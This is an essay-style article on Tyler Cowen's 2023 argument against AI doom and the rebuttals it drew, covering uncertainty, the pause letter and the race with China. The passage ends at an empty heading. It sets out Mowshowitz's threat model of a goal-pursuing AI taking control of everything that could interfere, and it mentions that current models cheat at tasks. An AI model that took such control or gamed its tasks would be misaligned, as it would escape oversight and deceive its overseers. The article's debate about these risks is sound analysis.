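# Tyler Cowen's 2023 stance on AI existential risk and the rebuttals it drew

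## What did Cowen argue in March 2023?

On 27 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the American economist Tyler Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on the blog Marginal Revolution. He argued that nobody can foresee where artificial intelligence leads, that predictions of an AI catastrophe therefore deserve little weight, and that America should go ahead with the technology. Within ten days, several writers who took the danger more seriously had answered him at length, and he had replied.

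Cowen teaches at George Mason University, co-writes the blog, and at the time wrote a column for Bloomberg. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), he described his new grant fund, Emergent Ventures, as meant for projects too weird, too small or too hard to measure for the big foundations, and said he made the final decision on each grant.

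An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Free Press reprinted the post that May, and there Cowen (2023) describes AGI more loosely as AI so good that nobody can tell it from human intelligence. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Cowen was addressing the worry that somebody will build AGI before anybody has solved alignment, and that the result will kill everyone or end human control over the future.

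### Cowen's views before 2023

Much of the outlook behind the post is already in Cowen's 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*, which argues that the wellbeing of people in the distant future counts for as much as ours. Economists routinely discount future money, but discounting wellbeing the same way has strange results. At 5 per cent a year, a harm five hundred years from now counts for about one forty-billionth of the same harm today. As Cowen put it on Conversations with Tyler, a nickel now could then outweigh the survival of the world some centuries later.

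Cowen argues that if the far future counts in full, economic growth matters most because it compounds. He told Wiblin that if our ancestors a thousand years ago had settled for a growth rate one percentage point lower, we would all now live in extreme poverty. The book's rule is therefore to maximise *sustainable* growth, so one of its central questions is how to make civilisation more stable.

The book also addresses the problem that nobody can trace an act's consequences very far, which philosophers call cluelessness. *Tyler Cowen*, a short profile by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists cluelessness among the subjects to which Cowen has contributed. He does not conclude that long-run thinking is hopeless. He advises backing goods large enough to stand out despite the uncertainty, above all growth, and holding detailed opinions about the far future loosely.

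Cowen had taken machine intelligence seriously as an economic force since at least 2013, when he published a book about it. But in late February 2022, just after Vladimir Putin declared a nuclear alert, he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?* (2022) that the topic of rogue AI "makes my head hurt" because it is so complicated. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner later presented the remark instead as Cowen's reaction to forecasts that AGI could come soon. Cowen did go on to doubt those forecasts. He took no particular technological advance for granted on any timescale, and he noted that for most of history economies had not grown at all. He also asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future, and warned readers not to count only those who became famous for getting something big right. He thought nuclear war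 was by far the greater danger, because nuclear weapons exist, work, and destroy things whether or not anyone "aligns" them.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, emailed Cowen to disagree. Cowen published the email on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022) and gave him the last word "for now". Karnofsky could not see how anyone could put the chance of transformative AI this century below one in three, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. He wrote that expert surveys, forecasting sites and estimates of the computing power needed all supported this, and that specific arguments for a date after 2100 were close to nonexistent. He compared the moment to early January 2020, when people knew enough about COVID to be highly alert but not enough to be sure.

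By the end of 2022, Cowen had worked out much of what he would argue in March. In *The Philosophy of Effective Altruism*, an online talk for the University of St Andrews on 15 December, Cowen (2022) again ranked war above AGI as a risk. His audience was interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and many of whose members rank AI among the greatest dangers. Cowen told them that small yearly risks add up. He gave no figure, but if the chance of a major nuclear war is one in a thousand each year, the chance over a thousand years is about 63 per cent. A civilisation with a horizon that short has little reason to plan around trillions of descendants among the stars, and such plans began to look to him like Pascal's wager, in which a minute chance of an enormous prize outweighs every ordinary consideration.

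Cowen asked his listeners to think about AI in national terms. He could see the case for stopping the technology if it could be stopped everywhere. Since nobody could do that, he argued, the choice was whether the United States or China came first, and he wanted it to be the United States. He was also pessimistic about alignment research. If AI becomes powerful enough to destroy everything, he said, the outcome depends on the least safe system, so researchers who succeeded with 97 per cent of systems would still face the danger from the other 3 per cent.

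### The post of 27 March 2023

In March 2023, Cowen wrote of AI as a transformational advance, though thirteen months earlier he had taken no advance for granted. His post is loose and full of asides, but its argument can be divided into six premises and a conclusion.

1. *Americans have lived in a stasis, and it is ending.* Stasis is Cowen's word for a period with two features: American dominance over much of the world, which kept Americans relatively safe, and an absence of truly radical technological change. Unless you remember the Second World War or the army drafted you for Korea or Vietnam, he writes, this has been your whole life, a bubble "outside of history". AI will end the technological calm. American dominance may go too, depending on Ukraine and Taiwan. Hardly anyone is ready for this, and Cowen regards nearly all the reactions he sees, hopeful and despairing alike, as "copes".

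2. *Nobody foresaw the effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels.* The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible. It also gave the world the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and Cowen connects it with the Wars of Religion. No one in Gutenberg's day had any real idea of this. People can forecast the short-term effects of a radical technology, imperfectly, but not the medium or long term, and Cowen makes no exception for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or for Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known predictor of AI doom. A second claim travels with the examples: humanity did well, on balance, to go ahead each time.

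3. *So every specific AI scenario is unlikely, catastrophe included.* When someone predicts a high existential risk from AGI, Cowen does not think the right response is to argue back on that person's terms. The right response is "radical agnosticism", in which all specific scenarios are "pretty unlikely". An AI catastrophe is a distant possibility, and so is every other future that anyone might describe. That it belongs on the list with the others should not impress anybody much.

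4. *Long argument biases people towards doom.* It is easier to destroy than to create, and destruction is easier to describe: "boom!" How a changed world would hang together is much harder to say. So people who reason about the future from a blank slate grow more pessimistic the longer they go on, and meanwhile they talk themselves into "an illusion of predictability". Cowen wants an inner Hayekian, or perhaps Popperian, to pull them back. Friedrich Hayek held that no single mind can gather the knowledge scattered through a society, and Karl Popper that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on discoveries not yet made. Cowen's specimen of the bad habit is a nine-part argument built on concepts from old posts on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded.

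5. *Staying put is not on offer.* Cowen imagines a reader asking whether you would board a plane if you had radical uncertainty about its landing. He answers that the stasis will end anyway, probably soon, so everyone faces the radical uncertainty whatever America decides about AI. The sensible question is whether "we at least get something for our trouble".

6. *AI brings benefits, and a delay would favour China.* Intelligence would become more freely available, and it could help with other existential risks. AI might also extend American dominance a little longer, since Americans lead the field. If they wait, they may get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. Cowen sees no prospect of an international agreement when governments cannot revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. He adds a point about character: a civilisation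 without the confidence to face a large dose of extra intelligence might perish anyway, with or without AI.

7. *So "take the plunge".* Cowen thinks this grows more obvious the longer the historical view one takes. In a sense Americans have plunged already, because they built, or at least tolerated, a decentralised society that lets people do such things.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 concern what anyone can foresee and how far to trust an argument that claims to foresee it. Premises 1, 5 and 6 concern which options are open and what each is likely to bring. Cowen needs both sets of premises to reach his conclusion, and he moves from foresight to options in the passage about the plane.

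Agnosticism alone supports neither proceeding with AI nor delaying it. If every specific scenario is unlikely, so is every specific good one, and not knowing where AI will lead is not a reason to proceed. The premises about options are not enough on their own either. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in two could accept that the stasis is over, that AI will do a great deal of good and that China is close behind, and still want to fight for every month of delay. Cowen has to undermine that estimate before the benefits and the rivalry with China can justify proceeding.

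Cowen considered the point about options important. When he replied to his critics in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), the first thing he accused the blogger Scott Alexander of ignoring was "my critical point that this is all happening anyway".

In the post, Cowen did not call the risk zero, but he gave no probability for catastrophe or any other outcome, and Alexander pressed him on this in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Cowen wrote that he favoured constructive work on alignment, just as people work to improve every other technology, and that he had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures. He was more critical at St Andrews, where he suspected that people who obsess over alignment had so far made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about the terrible things it could do. He expected the good to outweigh the bad considerably, at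 least where the change came from technology, but he also expected a large absolute amount of bad disruption.

### Chronology, March and April 2023

- 27 March: Cowen publishes the post.
- By 30 March: Alexander has replied, and so have Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, and the economics blogger Noah Smith. The anonymous author of Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023) links to all three that day, and notes that Smith broadly agrees with Cowen while Mowshowitz disagrees "at really quite some length".
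- 30 March: Cowen answers Alexander on Marginal Revolution, calling his account "a gross misrepresentation". Besides the point that AI is coming anyway, he says Alexander passed over historical reasoning, China, Hayek, and Knightian uncertainty, the kind to which nobody can attach a well-founded probability.
- Early April: in his Bloomberg column Cowen argues against the pause letter, the open letter of that March asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
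- By 4 April: Cowen has also blogged about a paper that claims natural selection favours AIs over humans. New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) quotes his verdict, that he does not understand why its author "sees so much force in his own paper".
- Shortly before 5 April: in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, Alexander points his readers to Cowen's answer and to his own answer to that.
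- 6 April: Aschenbrenner, a young researcher who had debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference and later worked on alignment at OpenAI, publishes his reply. He agrees that America is taking the plunge and must beat China, and asks Cowen what he proposes to do about alignment on the way.

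## Does radical uncertainty make an AI catastrophe unlikely?

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argued that Cowen had committed what he called the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, which is reasoning from "we have no idea how this will go" to "therefore, it will be fine". He thought people had made the same mistake about AGI for years, assuming it was decades off because they could not say when it would arrive. Then GPT-4 came out, which he thought already sort of qualified as AGI.

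Cowen calls existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future. "Distant" is a claim about probability, and his main support for it is that nobody can foresee the future. He never writes that AI will be fine, but this passage exposes him to the charge of treating uncertainty as a reason to think catastrophe is unlikely. Alexander admitted he had trouble finding a strong version of this inference, so he tried three.

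### From ignorance to a low number

Perhaps Cowen was relying on a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. His argument would then be that almost nothing kills humanity, so the estimate should stay near zero without strong evidence. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long, heading for Earth. Nobody would conclude that it is harmless just because they know nothing about it. No such ship has come before, so there is no base rate to use, and he thinks the same is true of AI that surpasses people.

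One can still estimate the risk from a reference class, a set of past cases that supplies the rate, but the estimate depends on the class chosen. Alexander gives two examples. None of perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0 per cent. But about a dozen times, by his count, a more intelligent human species has succeeded a less intelligent one, and the older species disappeared each time, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary case of each outcome to each class. This changes the estimates to about 1 per cent and 93 per cent, which are still far apart.

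Both reference classes have defects. Some of the dozen early human species that Alexander describes as "wiped out" probably evolved into their successors. The Neanderthals, whom Aschenbrenner cites in answer to Cowen's demand for historical reasoning, are a better case. The class of inventions can't include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to count it, and none of the inventions in it could pursue goals. Cowen's examples of fire and the printing press belong to this class, but he gives no argument for preferring it. Alexander later moved some way towards it. In 2024, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he agreed that the rarity of world-ending technologies should give anyone a low starting estimate, though AI is likelier to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts.

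Alexander next tries taking at face value Cowen's remark that all the possibilities are distant. On that reading, if there are 100 possible scenarios and doom is one of them, doom has a 1 per cent chance. The aliens might be scientists, or missionaries, or long dead, or in need of uranium, and each added possibility makes it seem less likely that they are murderous.

The argument depends on how the future is divided into scenarios, and nothing determines which list to use. If the list has only three outcomes, in which people die out, survive worse off or survive better off, and each is given an equal chance, the probability of extinction becomes 33 per cent without any new evidence. A long list does not necessarily make extinction unlikely either. Suppose each of 100 scenarios has a 1 per cent chance, and humanity ends in 40 of them, through an engineered plague in one, a war between machines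 in another, and so on. Every specific scenario is then "pretty unlikely", as Cowen says, but the chance of extinction is 40 per cent.

Alexander's last reading is that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. He compares this with early 2020, when doctors found no study showing that the new coronavirus spread between people and told the public there was "no evidence" that it did, although there was also no evidence that it didn't. Alexander would make a best guess in such cases, for example that an untested drug probably doesn't cure cancer, because most things don't. This reading fits Cowen least well, since he never asks for proof.

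Alexander ended by proposing that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50 per cent, and that if you give any other figure, you must be relying on some knowledge and should present it. It is fair to ask for that knowledge, but the 50 per cent has the defect he had just found in Cowen's argument, because it comes from dividing the possibilities in two. Wiblin, who had met the same rule in discussions of nuclear war, thought the fastest way to refute it was to ask for several probabilities at once. Someone who answers 50 per cent for a war within fifty years, and 50 per cent again for a war within a hundred, has left no chance of a first war in the second fifty years. The LessWrong post *On Having No Clue* points out that the reasoning is circular, since equal shares make sense only if you already believe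 that your divisions are equally likely.

Alexander's 2024 defence of the rule gives heads a 50 per cent chance for both a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias, because the number describes the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows. That works for the second coin because you could swap the labels "heads" and "tails" without changing your beliefs. Nobody thinks "extinction" and "survival" are interchangeable in that way. Alexander more or less grants this when he says that people reject 50 per cent for AI because they know quite a lot.

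Alexander therefore did not derive his own estimate from the three-outcome calculation, and the match between them is a coincidence. He put the risk at about 33 per cent in March 2023, after what he described as a lot of thought. Two weeks before Cowen's post, he had collected other people's estimates in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). They ranged from 2 per cent, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, to apparently above 90 per cent, from Yudkowsky. The median machine learning researcher in one survey gave 5 to 10 per cent. Alexander asked which of these figures Cowen meant by "distant".

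Cowen could fairly have answered that estimates ranging from 2 to 90 per cent, among people who have all studied the question, do not look like measurements. The range has not narrowed much since. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) found leading researchers still giving odds of 10 per cent, 20 per cent and sometimes far higher. Alexander's figure for extinction had fallen to 20 per cent by 2024. In June 2026, in *My AI Opinions*, he gave a 20 per cent chance that the first AIs beyond human power to stop will want to eliminate humanity, and 50 per cent if companies took only the care that ordinary commercial incentives encourage. If that doesn't happen, he sees a 30 per cent chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way. Combining the 20 and 30 per cent figures gives about a 44 per cent chance of existential catastrophe overall.

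### Choosing without probabilities

Cowen gave no figure for the risk when he replied on Marginal Revolution on 30 March. His complaints about history, Hayek and Knightian uncertainty concerned the method of Alexander's post, in which he found only "a narrow conception of rationalism". He wrote that plenty of arguments do not fit the categories of LessWrong posts, and he asked where the clergy, politicians and historians were among those calling for a pause. The confidence of those calling for one reminded him of the public health authorities in the pandemic, who he thought had been weak at seeing how a whole society fits together. Alexander had just used much the same people as his example of experts who treat missing evidence as a sign of safety.

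Cowen had some reason to complain. Alexander quotes the March post at length but leaves out the passage about the plane, and without it "take the plunge" does look like a non sequitur.

If Knightian uncertainty applies, Alexander has no right to demand a number. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think AI presents an even harder case than the one the economist Frank Knight described in 1921. Knight had in mind events that people can list but cannot assign odds to, whereas with advanced AI the list is incomplete. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* points out that writing down a number anyway is dangerous, because ignorance does not constrain the true value, which might be one in a hundred or one in a million, and any error carries into later calculations.

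Economists do have rules for choosing without a single set of odds. One of the first came from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler in 1989: maxmin expected utility, which *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes as a worst-case calculation. You keep a whole set *Q* of plausible probability distributions. For each option *f* you find the lowest expected utility that any distribution in *Q* gives it, and you choose the option whose lowest figure is highest:

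maximise over *f* the quantity min over *q* in *Q* of E_q[u(*f*)]

Cowen did not propose this rule, but applying it is one way to test how much Knightian uncertainty supports his case. Suppose a good future with AI is worth 100, a catastrophe 0, and continuing the old stasis 60. Also suppose the chance of catastrophe from going ahead could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent.

| Option | Value if all goes well | Plausible chance of catastrophe | Expected value, worst to best |
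|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | 1–50% | 50 to 99 |
| Stop, and the stasis lasts | 60 | 0% | 60 |
| Stop, with equal danger and equal rewards | 100 | 1–50% | 50 to 99 |
| Stop, with equal danger and no benefits from AI | 60 | 1–50% | 30 to 59.4 |

If stopping preserves the stasis, the rule favours stopping, which is worth 60, over going ahead, which is worth 50 in the worst case. That worst case is so low because the range of possible risks is so wide. Someone who could cap the risk of going ahead at 20 per cent would have a worst case of 80 and would proceed. So when there is a safe alternative, Knightian uncertainty strengthens the case of Cowen's opponents.

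If stopping is as dangerous and as rewarding as going ahead, the worst cases tie at 50 and the uncertainty favours neither. The last row represents Cowen's own view, in which the stasis ends anyway and those who stop gain nothing. Going ahead then wins by 50 to 30, but that margin comes entirely from the benefits of AI, not from the uncertainty. With these values, stopping wins again if its worst plausible risk is below one in six, and a radical agnostic cannot say whether it is. Cowen's case rests on his premise that there is no safe stasis, which is largely a claim about politics and China.

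Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suspected that much of the quarrel came from how people report their beliefs. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Ngo (2023) distinguishes people who state what their own model of the world implies from people who first adjust for flaws in the model that they cannot identify. When someone in the first group announces a 90 per cent chance of doom, someone in the second hears a claim to superhuman foresight and stops listening. Ngo sympathises with the adjustment. A person asked two hundred years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science of 2023 could not have thought of computer science, however carefully they reasoned.

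But the adjustment does not always lower the estimate. As a commenter on Ngo's post observed, doubt about your model is reassuring only if your fallback estimate is reassuring. If someone's model gives a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe and they trust it 60 per cent, their overall estimate is 54 per cent with a fallback of 1 per cent, and 74 per cent with a fallback of 50 per cent. An optimist whose model gives 1 per cent, with the same trust and a fallback of 10 per cent, ends up at nearly 5 per cent, more than four times the model's estimate.

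Cowen also worried that people grow gloomier the longer they spend imagining scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues want more scenarios, but they want different people to write them and estimate their probability. They cite an American terrorism insurance programme in which insurers estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, with details as specific as the street corner and the wind. They propose that teams invent AI disasters in similar detail and that underwriters repeatedly estimate the probability and cost of each. They expect this to restrain both pessimism and complacency, because an underwriter can give a vivid but implausible story very little weight. They also warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem, and Cowen's historical reasoning could be criticised for this.

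### Does doom need a scenario?

Mowshowitz granted Cowen much more than Alexander did. He agreed about fire and the printing press, thought almost every invention of the past ten thousand years had been good, and found the direct risks of GPT-4 acceptable. He disagreed with Cowen about what counts as a "specific scenario". Cowen treats catastrophe as one narrow possibility among many, while Mowshowitz thinks most paths lead to it once something more capable than people is pursuing goals.

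Mowshowitz argues that an AI that is smarter and faster than people and can copy itself will be much more powerful than they are. Somebody will give it an ambitious goal; in early 2023 people were already building tools to turn GPT into an agent, a system that acts towards a goal by itself. The most reliable way to achieve such a goal is usually to take control of anything that could interfere. The machines then control the future, and little that people value survives unless the machines' goals happen to match people's. This argument doesn't depend on a particular weapon, date or company, so ruling out individual scenarios does little to weaken it. Mowshowitz also thinks particular scenarios of rapid takeover are much more likely than Cowen allows, but he says his worry does not depend on them. Cowen describes people who argue themselves into doom because "boom!" is easy to say, but Mowshowitz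 almost never heard anyone rely on that.

This is a better objection than Alexander's because it gives a reason why the bad scenarios might be likely in total, but some of its support is weak. Mowshowitz notes that nearly all possible arrangements of matter, or possible minds, are worthless by human standards. This is scenario-counting again, with a list full of bad futures. Engineers do not pick an AI at random from all possible minds. They train it on human writing and reward it for behaviour people approve of. In his 2026 essay, Alexander lists the rarity of human-like values as a ground for pessimism. He weighs this against the fact that language models have so far seemed "surprisingly friendly", and evidence that training a model to be good in some respects also teaches it much of the rest of human morality. He also notes that many current models cheat at their tasks. An AI's default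 goals depend on how training works, and the short argument relies on an assumption about that.

Cowen and Mowshowitz also disagreed about whether anyone can usefully predict the long run. Mowshowitz took Cowen to be applying *Stubborn Attachments* by backing growth and giving up on forecasting anything beyond the short term. Using Cowen's own example of fire, he replied that someone alive when humans first used it could have correctly predicted, without foreseeing cities, that humans would harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. He added that the Greeks understood this well enough to tell the story of Prometheus, in which the gods forbid humans fire for fear of being displaced.

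The Greeks told that story long after people had mastered fire, and Mowshowitz wrote his prediction knowing how things turned out. He is only guessing when he says that many people in 1440 could have made good broad forecasts about printing. Still, a broad claim can be safe where a detailed one isn't, and Cowen makes broad claims himself. He holds that growth will benefit people centuries from now and that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and a consistent radical agnostic couldn't make either claim.

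Aschenbrenner responded by comparing track records. He agreed with Cowen that no specific scenario deserves much weight, and he put the chance of existential catastrophe within twenty years at only about 5 per cent. But Cowen had been just as sceptical of forecasts of rapid AI progress, which turned out to be right. The people who had expected that progress included Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, who worked on GPT-3 and on the paper that set out its "scaling laws", the regular improvement of models with size, data and computing power. They then left OpenAI to found Anthropic because, on Aschenbrenner's account, they thought OpenAI was doing too little about safety. Many people he knew had also bet on their forecasts by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia at a small fraction of the 2023 price.

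That record should make Cowen somewhat less confident that "no one can foresee those futures", but it only partly applies to predictions of catastrophe. The scaling researchers were extending a curve and could check it against each new model, whereas a permanent loss of human control has no earlier cases to extrapolate from. Aschenbrenner has a stronger argument when he says that the people building these systems do not know how to control much stronger ones. Cowen's doubts about prediction do not apply to that claim, because it describes the current state of the technology and comes from the people best placed to know.

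### Cowen as an empiricist

Cowen's position looks strongest if we read him as an heir of the philosopher David Hume. Hume held that we learn what causes what from experience, never from reasoning alone. "A sufficiently intelligent AI would destroy humanity" is a claim about cause and effect, and nobody has experience of such an AI. Hume also distrusted long chains of inference because he thought something was sure to upset them. Cowen makes the same point when he jokes about nine-part arguments, and the arithmetic partly supports him. If each of nine steps has a 90 per cent chance of being right, given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 39 per cent chance. At 80 per cent a step, it has a 13 per cent chance. Those figures are too low for anyone to be sure of doom, though most people wouldn't call either a distant possibility.

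On this reading, Cowen is recommending that we let people try things and correct the results, a policy with a good record, rather than forecasting that AI will go well. Hayek's point about scattered knowledge is one reason for the policy. Mowshowitz would accept much of this if the future still depended on what humans want and decide, but he expects advanced AI to end that dependence.

Popper's philosophy supports Cowen's position less than Cowen's aside about an "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" implies. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* describes a Popperian way of deciding without probabilities, in which people propose ideas, criticize them, and act on whichever idea survives best. A Popperian could therefore consistently refuse Alexander's demand for a percentage. But this method depends entirely on criticism, and in March Cowen advised against arguing with the case for doom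 on its own terms.

An empiricist also needs a way to gather experience, and Cowen suggests one in his reply when he writes that "we can't fix for more safety until we see more of the progress". That is sound advice for failures that people can survive and study, and by 2026 following it had produced real evidence, including the friendliness and the cheating that Alexander describes. But if a failure ended human control, nobody would be able to apply the lesson. For that case, Hume's principle supports a wide range of estimates and gives no special reason to choose a low one.

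## Was slowing AI down a real option?

Even if the old stasis was ending, as Cowen argued, America might still have been able to choose how fast it ended. So his advice to go ahead also depends on the claim that any attempt to slow AI down would fail or do more harm than good. The pause letter gave him a specific proposal to attack.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March and has gathered 31,810 signatures. It called on AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI work would continue. The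 letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. To show that societies can stop a dangerous technology, it cited human cloning, changes to the heritable genome, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

### Why Cowen opposed a pause

Cowen first responded in *The permanent pause?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He wrote that few people object to the institutions on the letter's list, but that regulation rarely works so well even in simpler fields. He asked how the signers expected Congress to handle the next debt ceiling crisis. He saw no awareness of public choice, the branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as people with their own interests. He also doubted that anyone could halt progress and still keep improving the safety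 tests.

In his Bloomberg column of 3 April, *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, Cowen (2023) argued that a slowdown would politicise AI, damage national security, and perhaps drive talented people out of some of America's most innovative companies, all for very little benefit. He thought that announcing even a voluntary pause would draw the attention of regulators and Congress. Someone would then have to decide what proof was needed to resume work, and the delay might never end once politicians had polarised the issue.

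The letter's wording gives that last worry some support. It says labs should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive. Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), was glad the letter existed but thought this burden of proof came close to a de facto ban, because no new technology with wide effects on society could ever meet it.

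The letter's precedents also give little support for a six-month pause, because societies did not limit their halt on human cloning to six months. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett sees a considerable chance that a pause, if one happened, would turn into an indefinite ban. He notes that it is unclear whether the bans on modifying human genomes will ever end. Mowshowitz had a better precedent in the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA and ended a moratorium they had called themselves.

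Mowshowitz's main reply was that Cowen had misread the proposal. He argued that at most four organisations could train anything beyond GPT-4 in the next six months, and that the letter asked them to agree not to, which required no law. He is only half right, because the letter also says governments should step in if the labs fail to agree, and Cowen's doubts about Congress apply fully to that fallback.

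Hardly anyone disputed that a six-month pause would achieve little directly. Mowshowitz expected the labs to keep gathering data, refining GPT-4 and connecting it to other software, then to train GPT-5 six months later with the benefit of nearly six months' extra progress. He wanted the pause because it would show the labs that they could cooperate, which he thought they would badly need to do later.

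But a pause that barely slowed the labs down seems unlikely to damage national security or drive away their staff. Those harms become serious only if the pause lasts, so most of Cowen's case depends on his prediction that it would last.

Cowen also asked how much further along we would have been in judging social media's harms if everyone had suspended it for six months in 2006 to ponder them. The historian Niall Ferguson quotes this analogy in BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023). The answer is presumably not much further, since people discovered those harms by using the product. But the letter left GPT-4 in use, so people would have kept learning from it. Testers also had plenty left to do. Mowshowitz points out that the GPT-4 that OpenAI released was substantially more capable than the version that an outside group, ARC, had checked for dangerous abilities.

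### What nobody could take back

Cowen's answer to Alexander, posted on Marginal Revolution on 30 March, relied more on facts than on political theory. He wrote that GPT models were hugely popular, cheap to run and useful to businesses and armies, and that several institutions already had them. He added that ordinary people find cloning "gross" but do not feel that way about chatbots. This is a good answer to the letter's list of precedents, because it is much easier to ban something that disgusts most voters and that few people want to buy.

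He also reported "remarkably little panic about AGI in DC", and did not expect that to change even if everyone there read LessWrong. Building large models no longer seemed prohibitively expensive to him, and open-source releases had already spread the technology, so he thought it was too late to contain it and people should live with it.

Mowshowitz accepted a good deal of this. In his reply to Cowen's original post, he wrote that he had no hope of preventing GPT-5 and knew nobody who had any. But the letter was aimed at future training runs, and only GPT-4 was already out. He regarded training as by far the best place to impose a limit, because it is slow and expensive and requires specialised equipment. Once a model's weights are public, as those of Meta's Llama already were, almost anyone can build on it.

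Aschenbrenner argued that any such limit would become harder to enforce, because better algorithms and chips make it easier every year to train a model of a given power. A cap at the level of GPT-4 might apply to four organisations in 2023 and many more a few years later, so keeping it would require ever wider surveillance. Mowshowitz conceded that government enforcement could become an "extreme dystopian" nightmare, and that he had no design that avoided this.

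In *Time* that week, Yudkowsky called for a complete worldwide moratorium and was willing to see airstrikes on "rogue data centers" to enforce it. Cowen focused on the airstrikes, asking whether they would extend to Beijing or Tel Aviv. Supporters of a slowdown were in an awkward position because the pause that labs might accept would do little by itself, while a more effective one would need somebody to impose it, possibly by force.

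### The race with China

Cowen called the China argument "all-critical". He thinks that China will catch up if America waits, and that no agreement can prevent it. A month after the pause column, he listed "the need to outrace China" among his priors, the beliefs he holds before looking at particular evidence, in *Second-guess AI 'experts'* (Cowen, 2023). He inferred it from a more general belief that national rivalries will always exist. He also observed that national security specialists, who deal with dangerous risks for a living, were not resigning to warn the world about AI.

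In his March 2023 reply to Cowen, Mowshowitz's fourth numbered disagreement was about treating the race as settled. If everyone assumes that the other side will never make a deal, he argued, everyone runs faster and takes less care. He was not convinced that China could make real progress by itself rather than imitate American work. If it couldn't, an American slowdown would slow China too.

Mowshowitz was willing to suppose that AGI could not be avoided. He imagined, using made-up numbers he did not endorse, that people die with 50 per cent probability if America builds it quickly and 75 per cent if China builds it. On such odds, he thought America should perhaps go ahead "with heavy hearts", but its leaders should state the odds rather than treat a 50 per cent risk as undefined and therefore close to zero.

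On his numbers, racing is the better choice only if those are the only two options. Suppose that a serious attempt at a joint slowdown succeeds with probability *p* and cuts the risk to 25 per cent, and that if it fails China gets there first. The overall risk is then 75 − 50*p* per cent, so the attempt is safer than racing if *p* is above one half. If a Chinese AGI carries a risk of 55 per cent instead of 75, the overall risk is 55 − 30*p* per cent, and *p* need only be above one in six.

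How strong the China argument is depends on how much worse a Chinese AGI would be. The lab's nationality matters a great deal if the AGI obeys its owners, but it should not matter very much if nobody can control the AGI, unless one side is a good deal more careful. Aschenbrenner had an obedient AGI in mind when he wrote that whoever leads in AI may be able to dominate the world, and that the free world had barely beaten back totalitarian powers twice in the last century.

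Mowshowitz's fifth disagreement was with Cowen's view of what would happen if America held back. Cowen thought that dangerous, disorderly history was about to return anyway. Mowshowitz replied that he had already lived through a good deal of it, including the arrival of the internet and the spring of 2020, and that people outside America also live in great physical safety. He did not expect the end of American dominance to endanger him, so he would not accept a substantial risk of ruin to postpone it. In response to Cowen's aeroplane analogy, he said that if everyone must eventually board, he would use the time before take-off to make the plane safer.

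Cowen predicted that the Chips Act would not change what China could do in the medium term and might even speed up its progress. The act mainly subsidises chip factories in America. Export controls, a separate policy that Aschenbrenner supported, deny China the most advanced chips. By spring 2026, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen to a record low of 55 per cent, and Chinese makers held 41 per cent. These figures fit Cowen's suspicion that American pressure helps Chinese industry, but controls that worked perfectly would also reduce Nvidia's share, and market share does not measure how good the Chinese chips are or how many China can make.

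### Aschenbrenner's alternative

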